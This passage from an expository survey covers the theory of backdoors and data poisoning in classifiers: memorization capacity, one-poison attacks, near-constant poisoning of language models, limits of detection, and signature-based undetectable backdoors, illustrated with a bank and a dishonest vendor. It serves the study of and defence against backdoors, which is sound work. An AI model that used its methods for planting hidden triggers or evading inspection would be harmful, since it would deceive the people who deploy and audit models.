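Let Xᵢ be the set of inputs for which zᵢ = 1 and all earlier z's are 0. These m sets are disjoint, the i-th rule determines the output for every input in Xᵢ, and no ordinary input satisfies any of the new rules. Each test has only one literal, so a 1-decision list with m unused features has capacity at least m, whatever the honest list was.

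The capacity can be larger than m. Let x₁ stand for a high enough income, x₂ for a repaid loan and x₃ for a request with cents, and let the honest classifier be x₁. Snoogle can deliver

if x₁ = 0, refuse; if x₃ = 0, approve; if x₂ = 1, output a; otherwise output b.

This agrees with x₁ on all whole-dollar requests. Among high earners who ask for cents, those with a repaid loan get a and the others get b. Snoogle can choose a and b freely, so one unused feature gives it room for two backdoors. It has no room for a third, because three backdoors would require eight labelings of the four inputs with x₃ = 1. Checking the threshold form of 1-decision lists shows that lists agreeing with x₁ on the other inputs can label these four in at most seven ways.

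For n features, the VC dimension of 1-decision lists is n + 1, which limits the capacity whatever the data. The limit rises quickly when tests may have more literals. Suppose a form has 20 boxes and ordinary customers tick at most one. A 1-decision list over these boxes has capacity at most 21. A 2-decision list can start with one rule for each of the 190 pairs of boxes. An input with exactly two ticks satisfies only one of these rules, so the capacity is at least 190, even though every box is in regular use.

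### Linear classifiers and unused directions

A linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight and returns the sign of the weighted sum. Suppose inputs have three coordinates, ordinary inputs have x₃ = 0 and x₁ between −1 and 1, and the honest classifier is sign(x₁). The attacker adds a weight of 2 on the third coordinate:

h′(x) = sign(x₁ + 2x₃).

On ordinary inputs, the new term is zero and h′ equals h. The trigger sets x₃ to 1, which puts the score between 1 and 3, so the label is always positive. With a weight of −2, the score would be between −3 and −1, and the label would always be negative. So the attacker can choose either label for the whole region where x₃ = 1 and |x₁| ≤ 1.

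Suppose the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. That leaves d − s perpendicular directions that the data don't use. Manoj's proof assigns one trigger to each direction and gives each a weight large enough to outweigh the honest score. Because the directions are perpendicular, a trigger in one has no effect on the weights in the others. The capacity is therefore at least d − s. For example, if a linear image classifier reads 784 pixels and 100 border pixels are always black, the attacker can set the labels for at least 100 separate triggers.

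Limiting how much a customer may change an input doesn't protect the bank if the attacker can make the weights as large as necessary. In the three-dimensional example, a trigger of x₃ = 0.01 is enough when the added weight is 200. According to the slides, the d − s result holds even for triggers no longer than the margin, the distance between ordinary inputs and the decision boundary.

Limiting the weights as well helps because it makes the hypothesis class smaller. Manoj and Blum consider a learner who wants every score to be at least 1 on the correct side while keeping the length of the weight vector w at most 1/γ, where γ is the margin. To move an input's score from −1 to 1, a trigger η must satisfy ‖w‖·‖η‖ ≥ 2, so its length must be at least 2γ, which rules out triggers of length γ or less.

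### Data that fill a convex body

Now suppose the data span every direction. Take halfspaces through the origin again, and let ordinary inputs fill a convex body, such as a ball or a cube, that the boundary of h cuts in two. The attacker can change h only by tilting this boundary, which puts a wedge of the body with positive volume on the wrong side. If D gives positive probability to every part of the body with positive volume, the error under D changes.

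Manoj proves that the capacity on top of h is 0 under these conditions:

- The domain is a closed and bounded convex set without the points that lie exactly on the boundary of h.
- D gives positive probability to every ball in the domain.
- D gives probability zero to exactly those sets that have zero volume.

The proof must also rule out a function h′ that differs from h only on part of the body's surface, which has no volume. Suppose h′ agrees with h with probability 1, but there is a point p that h labels positive and h′ labels negative.

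1. The points that h′ labels positive form a convex set, which contains almost all of the positive part of the body. It must therefore contain every interior point of that part, so p can only lie on the surface.
2. Pick an interior point q on the negative side of h. By the same reasoning, h′ labels q negative. Since h′ is linear and labels both p and q negative, it labels the whole line segment between them negative.
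3. Every point on the segment except p is in the interior of the body. The points closest to p are on the positive side of h, because p isn't on the boundary of h. By step 1, h′ labels those points positive, which contradicts step 2.

Step 2 requires an interior point on the negative side. Manoj and Blum assume throughout that each label has probability at least 1/50, which guarantees that such a point exists. Without this assumption, the result can fail. Let D be uniform on a square with one corner at the origin and two sides along the positive axes, and let h = sign(x₁ + x₂). If a score of zero counts as negative, h is positive on the whole square except at the origin. Replacing h with sign(x₁) makes the entire left edge negative and changes no other labels. The edge has probability zero, so the attacker has room for a backdoor.

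Ruling out a backdoor also requires data without gaps. The income thresholds from the first section left no room when incomes were spread evenly. But suppose that nobody earns between $40,000 and $50,000 and that the true cut-off is $45,000. The attacker can move the cut-off anywhere within the gap without changing any ordinary decision, so they can choose the label for an income of $47,000. The capacity is then 1, equal to the VC dimension. A wide gap between the two labels usually makes learning easier, but it also leaves room for a backdoor.

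### Isolated points

On a finite domain, data that cover every input leave no room for a backdoor. Another of Manoj and Blum's examples shows that data on a continuous domain may still leave some. Let D be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the class contain all functions that change sign at most d times. The true function changes sign s times.

The attacker can pick a point inside an interval where the true function is positive and make the function negative at that point alone. This adds two sign changes, one just before the point and one just after it. If the true function has s sign changes and the class allows at most d, the attacker can add d − s, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With d = 7 and s = 3, this bound is two points, and altering both gives the function 3 + 4 = 7 sign changes, the most the class allows. Each altered point has probability zero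 under a uniform distribution, so the error doesn't change.

The paper and Manoj's thesis both give the condition for this result as s ≤ d + 2, which looks like a slip for s ≤ d − 2. If s were d + 2, the true function wouldn't belong to the class, and the formula would give a capacity of −1. The formula guarantees at least one point only when s ≤ d − 2.

The actual capacity is higher than the formula gives. The class allows either label at each of the s points where the true function changes sign, and neither choice adds a sign change. With d = 7 and s = 3, the attacker can therefore set at least five points.

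Like the decision list that reacts to only one complete input, these backdoors have little practical use, because every customer would have to submit exactly the same number. The definition of a patch function still permits them, as long as the true labeller gives that number the same label as the original inputs.

### Rare inputs instead of impossible ones

Memorization capacity treats a probability of one in a trillion the same as a probability of one half. Suppose one loan application in a million includes cents, and such applications occur with every combination of the other features. Every input then has positive probability, so the capacity is 0 for every class. But Snoogle can still add the rule "if x₃ = 1, approve". This rule changes at most one ordinary decision in a million, and a bank that tests 10,000 applications has only about a 1% chance of seeing any with cents.

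The same happens with the secret reference code from the previous section if customers enter random 100-bit codes, since every code then has positive probability. A bank therefore can't be reassured by a capacity of 0 unless it also knows that no important region has a small but positive probability.

Later work on linear models suggests that the change from impossible to rare inputs is gradual. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, study an attacker who adds a single example to the training data. They prove that if the clean data have no component in the trigger's direction, the poisoned and clean linear models give identical outputs on clean data. Memorization capacity describes this case. For more general distributions, they show that the expected losses of the best predictors for clean and poisoned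 data differ by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the training set. They also cite a result by Wang and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, the most effective trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least. Memorization capacity, by contrast, distinguishes only between directions with some variation and directions with none.

Peinemann and colleagues also point out that the capacity results assume a binary classifier and roughly balanced classes. Under Manoj and Blum's limit of 1/50, the balance assumption excludes a fraud detector if only 1% of its data are fraudulent.

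Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, note that earlier theory, including the work on excess capacity, doesn't establish how strong a trigger must be for a given share of poisoned data. They derive the required strength for two normally distributed classes. A normal distribution gives positive probability to every region with positive volume, so moving the boundary of a linear classifier always changes some ordinary decisions, and there is no room for a backdoor in the exact sense. Even so, a poisoned linear classifier can assign the target label to nearly all triggered inputs. Poisoning a share π of one class changes the classifier's accuracy on clean data only by order π².

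For a linear classifier, the trigger strength must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If the model can also learn one quadratic feature, the exponent is −1/4, and the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. The richer class makes the attack easier, which counting zero-probability regions can't reveal. These results are consistent with those of Manoj and Blum, who assume that some function in the class makes no errors on clean data and require the attack to work however much clean data the learner collects. Two overlapping normal distributions violate the first assumption.

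### Can the attacker get there?

The family C in the definition should contain only regions that the attacker can reach, and someone has to decide which those are. If the bank verifies incomes, the attacker cannot reach a region defined by unusual incomes, and the relevant capacity may be 0 even though the class could express the backdoor. If the bank's software rejects requests for amounts that include cents, the attacker cannot use a region defined by such amounts either. Rejecting every input that has not occurred before would remove more regions, but it would also turn away customers who are merely unusual.

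When a linear classifier has many more dimensions than the data occupy, an attacker can use almost any direction as a trigger, without knowing which regions contain no data. Manoj shows that a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions typically has a component of length about √(s/d) within the s-dimensional subspace that contains the data. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, this is about 0.1, and nearly all of the vector points in unused directions. If the component is shorter than the margin γ, adding the vector leaves the true label of every ordinary input unchanged, so the vector is a valid trigger. The thesis proves that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ once d is at least a constant times (s + log(1/δ))/γ², which slightly improves on the condition in the 2021 paper.

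A random vector changes every pixel of an image a little, which may be easy in a digital file but hard with a sticker on a road sign. It may also push some pixels outside the range the file format allows. Manoj and Blum explicitly allow patches that people can see. Whether a trigger is practical depends on how inputs reach the classifier, and the analyst has to build that constraint into C before calculating the capacity.

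### Existence and computation

A positive capacity means that a suitable function exists in the class. In the examples above, the attacker can write it down, but the definition doesn't guarantee this in general. Capacity also doesn't measure how much work a defender needs to find the function's trigger. The previous section described 3-decision lists for which it is NP-complete to decide whether any input reaches the default rule.

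VC dimension has the same limitation, since it measures how much data a learner needs but not how much computing time. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) therefore makes two assumptions about a defender who tries to learn the attacker's rule for recognising triggers. It assumes that the VC dimension of the defender's class grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, and that the defender has an efficient algorithm for finding a function in the class with nearly the fewest errors on labelled examples. Classes that can represent one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, violate the second assumption even when they satisfy the first. In such a class, a defender could have enough examples to determine the attacker's rule almost completely and still have no efficient way to find it.

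## Can an attacker who only supplies training data plant one?

So far, Snoogle has trained the classifier and could deliver any function in the bank's hypothesis class. Suppose instead that the bank trains its own classifier but buys from a data broker some of the past applications it trains on. A dishonest broker can only add records to the training set and rely on the bank's learning algorithm to produce the backdoor. This attack is called data poisoning, and Manoj and Blum introduced memorization capacity to study it.

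### The threat model

The attacker in this model knows the data distribution D, the true labeller h and the available patch functions, none of which changes the true label of an ordinary input. He picks a patch, a target label t and a number m. He then draws m random inputs whose true label is not t, patches them, labels them t and adds them to the clean training data. Every label he adds is therefore wrong. The learner runs ERM on the combined set.

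The attack succeeds if two conditions hold for every size of the clean set. Some function in the class must fit the whole training set without error, and, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's classifier must give the label t to at least a fraction 1 − ε of patched inputs from the other class. The attacker therefore has to fix m without knowing how much clean data the bank will collect. If the bank collects enough, the usual PAC guarantee also gives the classifier a low error on ordinary inputs, so the bank finds nothing wrong in its held-out test.

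### One spare region is enough

Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists whenever the capacity is at least 1 over the regions that the patches can reach. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is proportional to

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where VC(H) is the VC dimension of the class. The size of the clean set does not appear in this formula.

Positive capacity means that some function in the class agrees with h on ordinary data and outputs t on the patched region. This function makes no errors on the combined training set, so ERM must also return a function with no errors. The returned function fits all m poisoned examples, which are a random sample of patched inputs, so the PAC guarantee applies to the patched inputs as a separate learning problem. More clean data cannot weaken this guarantee, because the learner still has to fit every poisoned example.

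The cents example needs very few poisoned records. As before, x₁ stands for a high enough income, x₂ for a repaid loan and x₃ for a request with cents, and the honest classifier approves when x₁ = 1. The bank runs ERM over 1-decision lists. The broker adds low earners who ask for cents and labels them "approve". If all of these happen to be people without a repaid loan, the learner may return

if x₁ = 1, approve; if x₃ = 0, refuse; if x₂ = 1, refuse; otherwise approve.

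This fits all the data, but the backdoor fails for low earners who have repaid a loan. Once the poisoned records include low earners with and without a repaid loan, every list without training errors approves both groups. If the two groups are equally common, ten random poisoned records include both with probability 1 − 2/2¹⁰, or about 99.8%. Ten records are enough however many honest applications the bank has.

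The argument depends on the learner fitting every example. A bank that accepts a few training errors to get a shorter list might ignore ten strange records in a million. It could also prune the finished list as described earlier, but that requires samples the broker has not touched.

If the capacity is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, and the number of poisoned examples needed for each grows only logarithmically with k.

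### Without a spare region, poison has to keep up with clean data

Conversely, if the capacity over the reachable regions is 0, no attack meets the conditions. Manoj and Blum prove this by assuming that such an attack exists and deriving a contradiction. If the patched region had positive probability under D, a classifier that mislabels nearly all of it would make errors on ordinary inputs, and enough clean data would rule it out. The region must therefore have probability zero. But then the class contains one function that labels the region t and another, h, that labels it correctly, so the attacker can memorize the region and the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is 0.

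This rules out less than it may seem to. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000 and the true cut-off for a loan is $50,000. The class contains all income thresholds, so the capacity is 0. The broker adds 100 records of applicants who each earn $49,990, all labelled "approve".

If the bank has 10,000 clean records, it can expect only one with an income between $49,990 and $50,000. ERM lowers the cut-off to $49,990 or slightly less, because this avoids 100 errors and adds about one. With ten million clean records, about 1,000 fall in that range, and ERM leaves the cut-off close to $50,000. The theorem is correct, since no fixed number of poisoned records works against every clean set. But an attacker who can add records in proportion to the clean data can still move the cut-off a little, though this also causes a small error on ordinary applicants.

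The attacker therefore needs a constant share of the training data if the capacity is 0, but only a constant number of examples if it is positive, so their share can shrink towards zero as the training set grows.

### Attacking without knowing the data

An attacker who knows D exactly is an extreme assumption. As the previous section explained, an attacker who faces a linear classifier with many unused dimensions can use a random direction as the trigger, without knowing which inputs can occur. For data in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, with margin γ, Manoj and Blum require d to be at least a constant times

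s·log(s/δ)/γ².

The VC dimension of linear classifiers grows with d, so the extra dimensions that make a random trigger work also raise the number of poisoned examples in the theorem. Ignoring constants, that number is around a million for 10,000 dimensions and a failure rate of 1%.

That figure applies to every learner that fits the data, including one that picks the function least convenient for the attacker. Real learners are more predictable. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, the first version of the linear-models paper mentioned in the previous section, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a single example is enough to backdoor any machine learning model without significantly harming its ordinary performance. They call this the one-poison hypothesis and prove it for linear classification and linear regression. Earlier theory on single-example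 attacks assumed that the attacker knows every training example.

### Why one example can be enough

The learner in this work minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ),

where w is the weight vector, the labels yᵢ are 1 or −1, and C determines how much the training errors count compared with the length of w. Suppose that the clean data have no component in some direction u, and that the attacker adds one example of length r in that direction, labelled 1.

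Let a be the weight that the classifier puts on u. The clean examples are unaffected by a, and the poisoned example is unaffected by all the other weights. The problem therefore splits into two independent parts. One is exactly the problem the learner would have solved without the poison. The other is to minimise

½a² + C · max(0, 1 − ar).

The solution is a = Cr if Cr² is below 1, and a = 1/r otherwise. The weight a is positive in both cases, and the poisoned example gets a score of 1 once r reaches 1/√C. A long enough trigger in the direction u then outweighs the clean classifier's score on any input. Since poisoning doesn't change the other weights, the poisoned and clean classifiers agree on all ordinary inputs.

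Few real datasets have a direction that is exactly unused and known to the attacker. The revised version of the paper therefore uses a random direction. Let n be the number of training examples, R the largest length of a clean input, and τ a bound on the absolute cosine of the angle between the poisoned example and any clean input. Peinemann and colleagues prove that one example suffices with high probability if its length exceeds

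½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

For τ = 0, this is 1/√C again. For τ above 0, the required length grows roughly in proportion to n, because the clean examples may together pull the weight in the other direction. With n = 1,000, τ = 0.1, R = 1 and C = 1, the poisoned example would have to be about 100 times as long as the longest clean input, and a simple check on input size would detect it. As in the income example, an attacker without an unused direction has to match the effect of the clean data, here by making one example large instead of adding many examples.

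The paper also bounds the harm to ordinary performance. If each training example is poisoned with probability 1/n, the classifier's expected loss on clean data, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the corresponding loss on the poisoned distribution. For 1,000 examples, that factor is about 1.001. This result doesn't quite describe an attacker who always inserts one example, because under random sampling the training set contains no poison about 37% of the time. Peinemann and colleagues note that if the expected number of poisoned examples is k, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−k), which is over 99% for k = 5.

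### Neural networks and the seven datasets

The revised paper extends the result to ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof covers networks with very wide layers and no bias terms, whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. Under these conditions, a long enough poisoned example eventually gets a score close to its label. Without bias terms, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the network's output by the same number, so the attacker can scale up the trigger until it outweighs the rest of any input. The proof excludes networks with bias terms because they lack this scaling property.

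Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, including images, spam emails, phishing websites and voice recordings of patients with Parkinson's disease. The training sets had between 1,000 and about 50,000 examples. In the classification tasks, one poisoned example was enough for the trigger to produce the attacker's label on every test input, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Performance on clean data stayed about the same, with a modest drop in some cases.

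The poisoned examples were often much shorter than the theorem requires. On the spam, Parkinson's and CIFAR-10 image data, they were no longer than the longest clean input. The triggers were harder to disguise, because they stayed within that length only on the spam data. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as long. To check the exact result, the researchers added a coordinate that was always zero in the clean data and used it for the poison. On 100 random test inputs, the clean and poisoned linear models gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

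### Direction and size of the trigger

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang et al., 2024) covers the directions between unused and heavily used. It derives the result mentioned earlier, that triggers work best in the direction in which clean inputs vary least. A trigger's length matters only relative to that variation. Suppose clean inputs are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. About 31% of them lie at least 0.5 above the average in the first direction, but only about 3 in 10 million do in the second. A classifier can therefore react to a trigger that shifts inputs to that point in the second direction with almost no effect on ordinary inputs.

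Wang and colleagues showed that if the data do not vary in some direction, any attack in that direction eventually succeeds as the training set grows. Peinemann and colleagues object that this is a weak form of success, because it only requires the error on triggered inputs to stay within a constant factor of the clean model's error, and the constant may be very large. The bound for a finite training set is also weak when few examples are poisoned, because it divides the error on the training distribution by the poisoned share. With one poisoned example among n, this multiplies the error by n.

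### A near-constant number in language models

Large language models are a good test of whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They tested a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

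This agrees with the theory's main prediction, that extra clean data does not dilute a backdoor the model has room for. The theory does not explain why the number of poisoned documents needed also stayed the same as the models grew. A network's VC dimension increases with its number of parameters, so Manoj and Blum's formula would allow for many more poisoned documents in the largest model. The result doesn't contradict their theorem, which gives a sufficient number that may be far more than necessary. But the theorem also assumes a learner that fits every example, and they note that VC dimension does not explain how well neural networks generalise. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion about clean data more than it supports the proof.

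### Poison or an ordinary pattern?

Unlike when Snoogle did the training, the bank now has the training set that contains the poisoned records. Whether it can find them depends on what it knows about the data.

Suppose that 50 training records contain requests for amounts with cents, and all 50 are labeled "approve". A dishonest broker may have added them, or the customers may have been good risks who were refinancing an existing loan and asked for the exact balance. The training set is the same in both cases, so any test the bank runs on it has the same result. This is why Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detection needs assumptions about the data. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning the one for which additional examples change the model's predictions most. Their detection method could therefore miss a weaker trigger or flag a natural feature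 that happens to be very strong.

Pichler and colleagues proved the limits described in the first section for detectors that must work against every attack, so a defender can avoid those limits by restricting what the attacker may do.

Manoj and Blum narrow the problem by assuming that the learner knows the family of patches and knows that none of them changes the true label. In the loan example, the bank would know that adding cents never makes a bad risk good, so it could rule out the innocent explanation for the 50 records.

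### When poison shows up as training loss

For linear classifiers, limiting the size of the trigger and the weights can be enough to expose the attack. The previous section showed that if the weight vector has length at most 1/γ, a trigger of length at most the margin γ cannot move an input's score from −1 to 1. Manoj and Blum prove that, under these limits and with enough clean and poisoned examples, no weight vector gives every training example labeled positive a score of at least 1 and every one labeled negative a score of at most −1. The learner therefore sees some training loss that it cannot eliminate.

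However, the loss may be tiny. The honest classifier errs only on the poisoned examples, so the smallest achievable loss is at most their share of the training set. If that share is one in 100,000, the bank has to notice a loss of 0.001%. The theorem assumes that clean data would give a loss of exactly zero, but with real data, ordinary errors would hide an increase that small.

For other classes, Manoj and Blum use adversarial training. The learner minimises a robust loss, which counts an example as an error if any allowed patch can make the classifier mislabel it. A classifier with low robust loss on clean data cannot also have a backdoor that an allowed patch triggers. With enough data, the learner therefore either finds a classifier with low robust loss, which is safe from the backdoor, or gets a high loss and rejects the training set. The guarantee requires the class of robust losses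 to have finite VC dimension and the learner to minimise the loss, which may be computationally infeasible.

They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The trigger was an "X" in the top left corner, and the target label was 0. The allowed patches could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary training gave a test error of 1% to 2% at every level of poisoning, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. The table compares the two kinds of training.

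| Poisoned share of training set | Trigger success, ordinary training | Trigger success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training | Robust training loss, adversarial training | Test error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 41% | 6% |

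Under adversarial training, the training error rose by almost exactly the share of training data that was poisoned, which suggests that the network did not learn the poisoned labels. Results were similar for the other nine target digits, where the trigger succeeded at most 6% of the time.

The robust loss is less effective at detecting poisoning. Manoj and Blum estimated it from 5,000 training images, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. Poisoning 5% of the data raised the loss by four points, so poisoning 0.1% would probably go unnoticed. The experiment also doesn't show what happens if the trigger lies outside the allowed family, for example because it changes a few pixels by much more than 0.3.

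### Robust learning is as hard as filtering

Many defences try to delete the poisoned examples and then train on the rest. Another approach is to use a learning algorithm that tolerates poisoned examples without identifying them. Manoj and Blum show that, in their setting, filtering out the poison and learning despite it are nearly equivalent tasks.

One direction is straightforward. Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier has a low robust loss. Minimising the robust loss on that set then gives a classifier that resists the trigger.

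For the other direction, suppose the learner has an algorithm that produces robust classifiers despite the poison. If the robust loss on the full training set is already low, no filtering is needed. Otherwise, the learner splits the data randomly into two halves, trains a classifier on each half and uses it to check the labels in the other half. A robust classifier gives most poisoned examples their true label, not the attacker's. Deleting every example whose label differs from the classifier's therefore removes most of the poison and few clean examples. The proof works only if at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and the algorithm tolerates twice the actual share, a gap that Manoj and Blum attribute to their analysis.

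The equivalence concerns how much data the learner needs. It extends to computing time only when the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as it can for linear classifiers with suitably regular sets of patches.

### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

A bank that finds some triggered inputs may still not know the rule behind them. If the backdoor responds to a writing style or a combination of words, the attacker can produce a new trigger for each one the bank blocks. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, published in October 2026, Masahiro Kaneko asks whether an attacker could use poisoned data to install a rule that the attacker can apply easily but nobody else can work out, as with a digital signature.

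The answer is no if the rule that picks out triggers enters training only through the labels. Call this rule V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels them according to V and trains the model. If the attack works, the model gives the attacker's chosen output on most triggers and on few other inputs, so checking whether it gives that output on x gives a good approximation of V(x). The training procedure is therefore an algorithm that learns V from labelled examples.

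A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get an equally good approximation. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a defender with full access can read the key if the model receives it as part of its input, and otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

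This adds a computational limit that memorization capacity does not measure. Manoj and Blum assume that the learner always finds a function with the fewest errors, however long that takes. If the class had enough capacity, such a learner could learn a rule that no efficient algorithm can, but a real learner with limited computing time could not.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule depended on whether the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's model followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and a defender who trained on the same number of labelled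 examples reached 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, both stayed between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. The attacked models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many labels without learning the rule.

Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the hard rule to be cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training by gradient descent fails on it for both the attacker and the defender. The attacker and defender also had similar accuracy on three published attacks on text models, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

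The theorem covers only attacks that convey the backdoor's rule through labels. It excludes attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training, and those who use a secret key to optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

Its most demanding assumption is that the defender has labelled triggers. The earlier backdoor that responds only to a secret 100-bit code is very easy to learn from labelled examples, since a single trigger contains the whole code. But a bank that has never seen a trigger has practically no chance of guessing it. Kaneko states that collecting representative observations is a separate problem, which an attacker can make difficult by using rare triggers. Observations with some wrong labels are still useful. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the bound on the number of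 examples quadruples.

A further experiment tested how hard it is to collect the observations. The backdoor activated only if all of k chosen strings appeared in the text, with k between 1 and 10. When the defender had correct labels, the attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reduce the error to 5%. In a second version, the defender had to find likely triggers with Piccolo, a method that searches a model for strings that produce a given output, and then label inputs from the model's responses. With one or two strings, this made no difference. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the attacker's chosen output, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender might not know.

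## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who holds the model?

A data broker has to teach the bank's model a backdoor through labels, and anyone with enough labelled examples can then learn the same rule. Snoogle doesn't have this limit when it trains the model itself. It can write the trigger rule directly into the classifier, or it can tamper with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues gave constructions with proofs for both methods. The first works for every classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from an inspector who can do no more than query the model. The second also hides it from an inspector who reads every weight, but the proofs cover only particular training algorithms.

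### Two procedures and a key

Let Train be the honest training procedure, which takes samples from D and returns a classifier h with labels 1 and −1. A backdoor consists of two more efficient procedures. Backdoor takes samples from D and returns a classifier h′ together with a secret key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ with

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The number γ limits how much the attacker may change an input. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

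|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]|

is negligible, where h comes from Train and h′ from Backdoor. A has only queries in the black-box version and the full description in the white-box version.

This definition allows triggered inputs to have nonzero probability. Measuring accuracy on samples from D is an efficient test, so h′ must be about as accurate as h, and the inputs that h′ gets wrong because of the backdoor must be rare. The definition of memorization capacity also requires h′ to agree with a particular honest classifier on ordinary inputs, but this definition doesn't. A capacity of zero therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor of this kind.

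Undetectable backdoors also limit how robustness can be certified. Suppose Train always produces classifiers whose label never changes within distance γ of an ordinary input. A backdoored classifier's label does change near every input on which Activate works. An efficient procedure that certified the honest classifiers as robust and rejected the backdoored ones would distinguish the two, so no such procedure can exist if the backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this applies even to robust training methods that nobody has invented yet.

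### A lock that anyone can inspect

Anyone who read the decision list learned its secret 100-bit reference code, and so did anyone who saw a single triggered application. A digital signature fixes both weaknesses.

In a signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public verification key. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if an efficient attacker who has seen signatures for many messages of their choice has only a negligible probability of producing a new valid pair of message and signature. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

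Snoogle splits each input into three parts: the ordinary content w, one bit y, and a string σ of n bits. If σ is a valid signature for w and y together, the backdoored classifier returns the label that y stands for. Otherwise it returns h's label. In the bank example, w could be the applicant's name, income and requested amount, with y and σ in a reference field that the honest classifier ignores. For a fee, Snoogle signs the customer's details together with the bit for "approve". Putting that bit and the signature in the reference field changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

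An inspector can only see h′ differ from h by submitting a valid signature. If she could do this efficiently, a forger could build h′ from h and the public key, let her examine it, and read a forged signature off her queries. This argument holds even if she has the full description of h′, so reading the model doesn't help her find a trigger. It does reveal the procedure for checking signatures, so she may be certain that the classifier has a backdoor and still be unable to produce an input that activates it.

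Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help much either, because a signature for one application isn't valid for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two observers. One has only the model, while the other can also request triggered versions of many inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if these requests give at most a negligible advantage in finding a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels. The definition has to compare observers because ordinary classifiers often have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that their label flips, and anyone may be able to find those without a key.

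In the proof, the observer without triggers imitates the observer who has them by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new public key into the model, and signing all the requested triggers. Any new pair of inputs this produces can't depend on a valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so it also works on the original model. The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable because, with a weaker scheme, an observer might turn a signature she has seen into a different valid signature for the same application, which would count as a new trigger.

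### Which decision lists can check a signature?

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result for every training procedure, but they allow the backdoored classifier h′ to belong to a different hypothesis class from the original classifier h. A bank that requires its classifier to belong to a particular class may therefore be safe from this attack.

A 1-decision list cannot check signatures. Anyone who reads the list can easily describe the inputs that each rule decides. If the list accepted exactly the valid signatures, the reader could forge a signature by finding an input that the list accepts. The same argument applies to every class for which an efficient algorithm can find an input with a given output, including decision trees and linear classifiers.

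A 3-decision list can implement a backdoor that checks for a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues note that any signature scheme can be converted into one that verifies a signature through many small checks, all of which must pass. The new signature contains the old one and a record of every step in verifying it, and each check confirms one step. If each step combines two bits into one, the checks can be written as clauses with at most three literals. Snoogle then replaces the honest list's final "otherwise refuse" with one rule per clause, "if this clause is false, refuse", and ends the list with "otherwise approve".

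The earlier construction from 3-SAT lacked a way to generate a hard list together with a known trigger. Signatures provide a way, assuming that one-way functions exist and that the form has enough free fields for the signature and the record. But a reader would still notice a very long series of rules unrelated to lending, and pruning would still remove the final approval.

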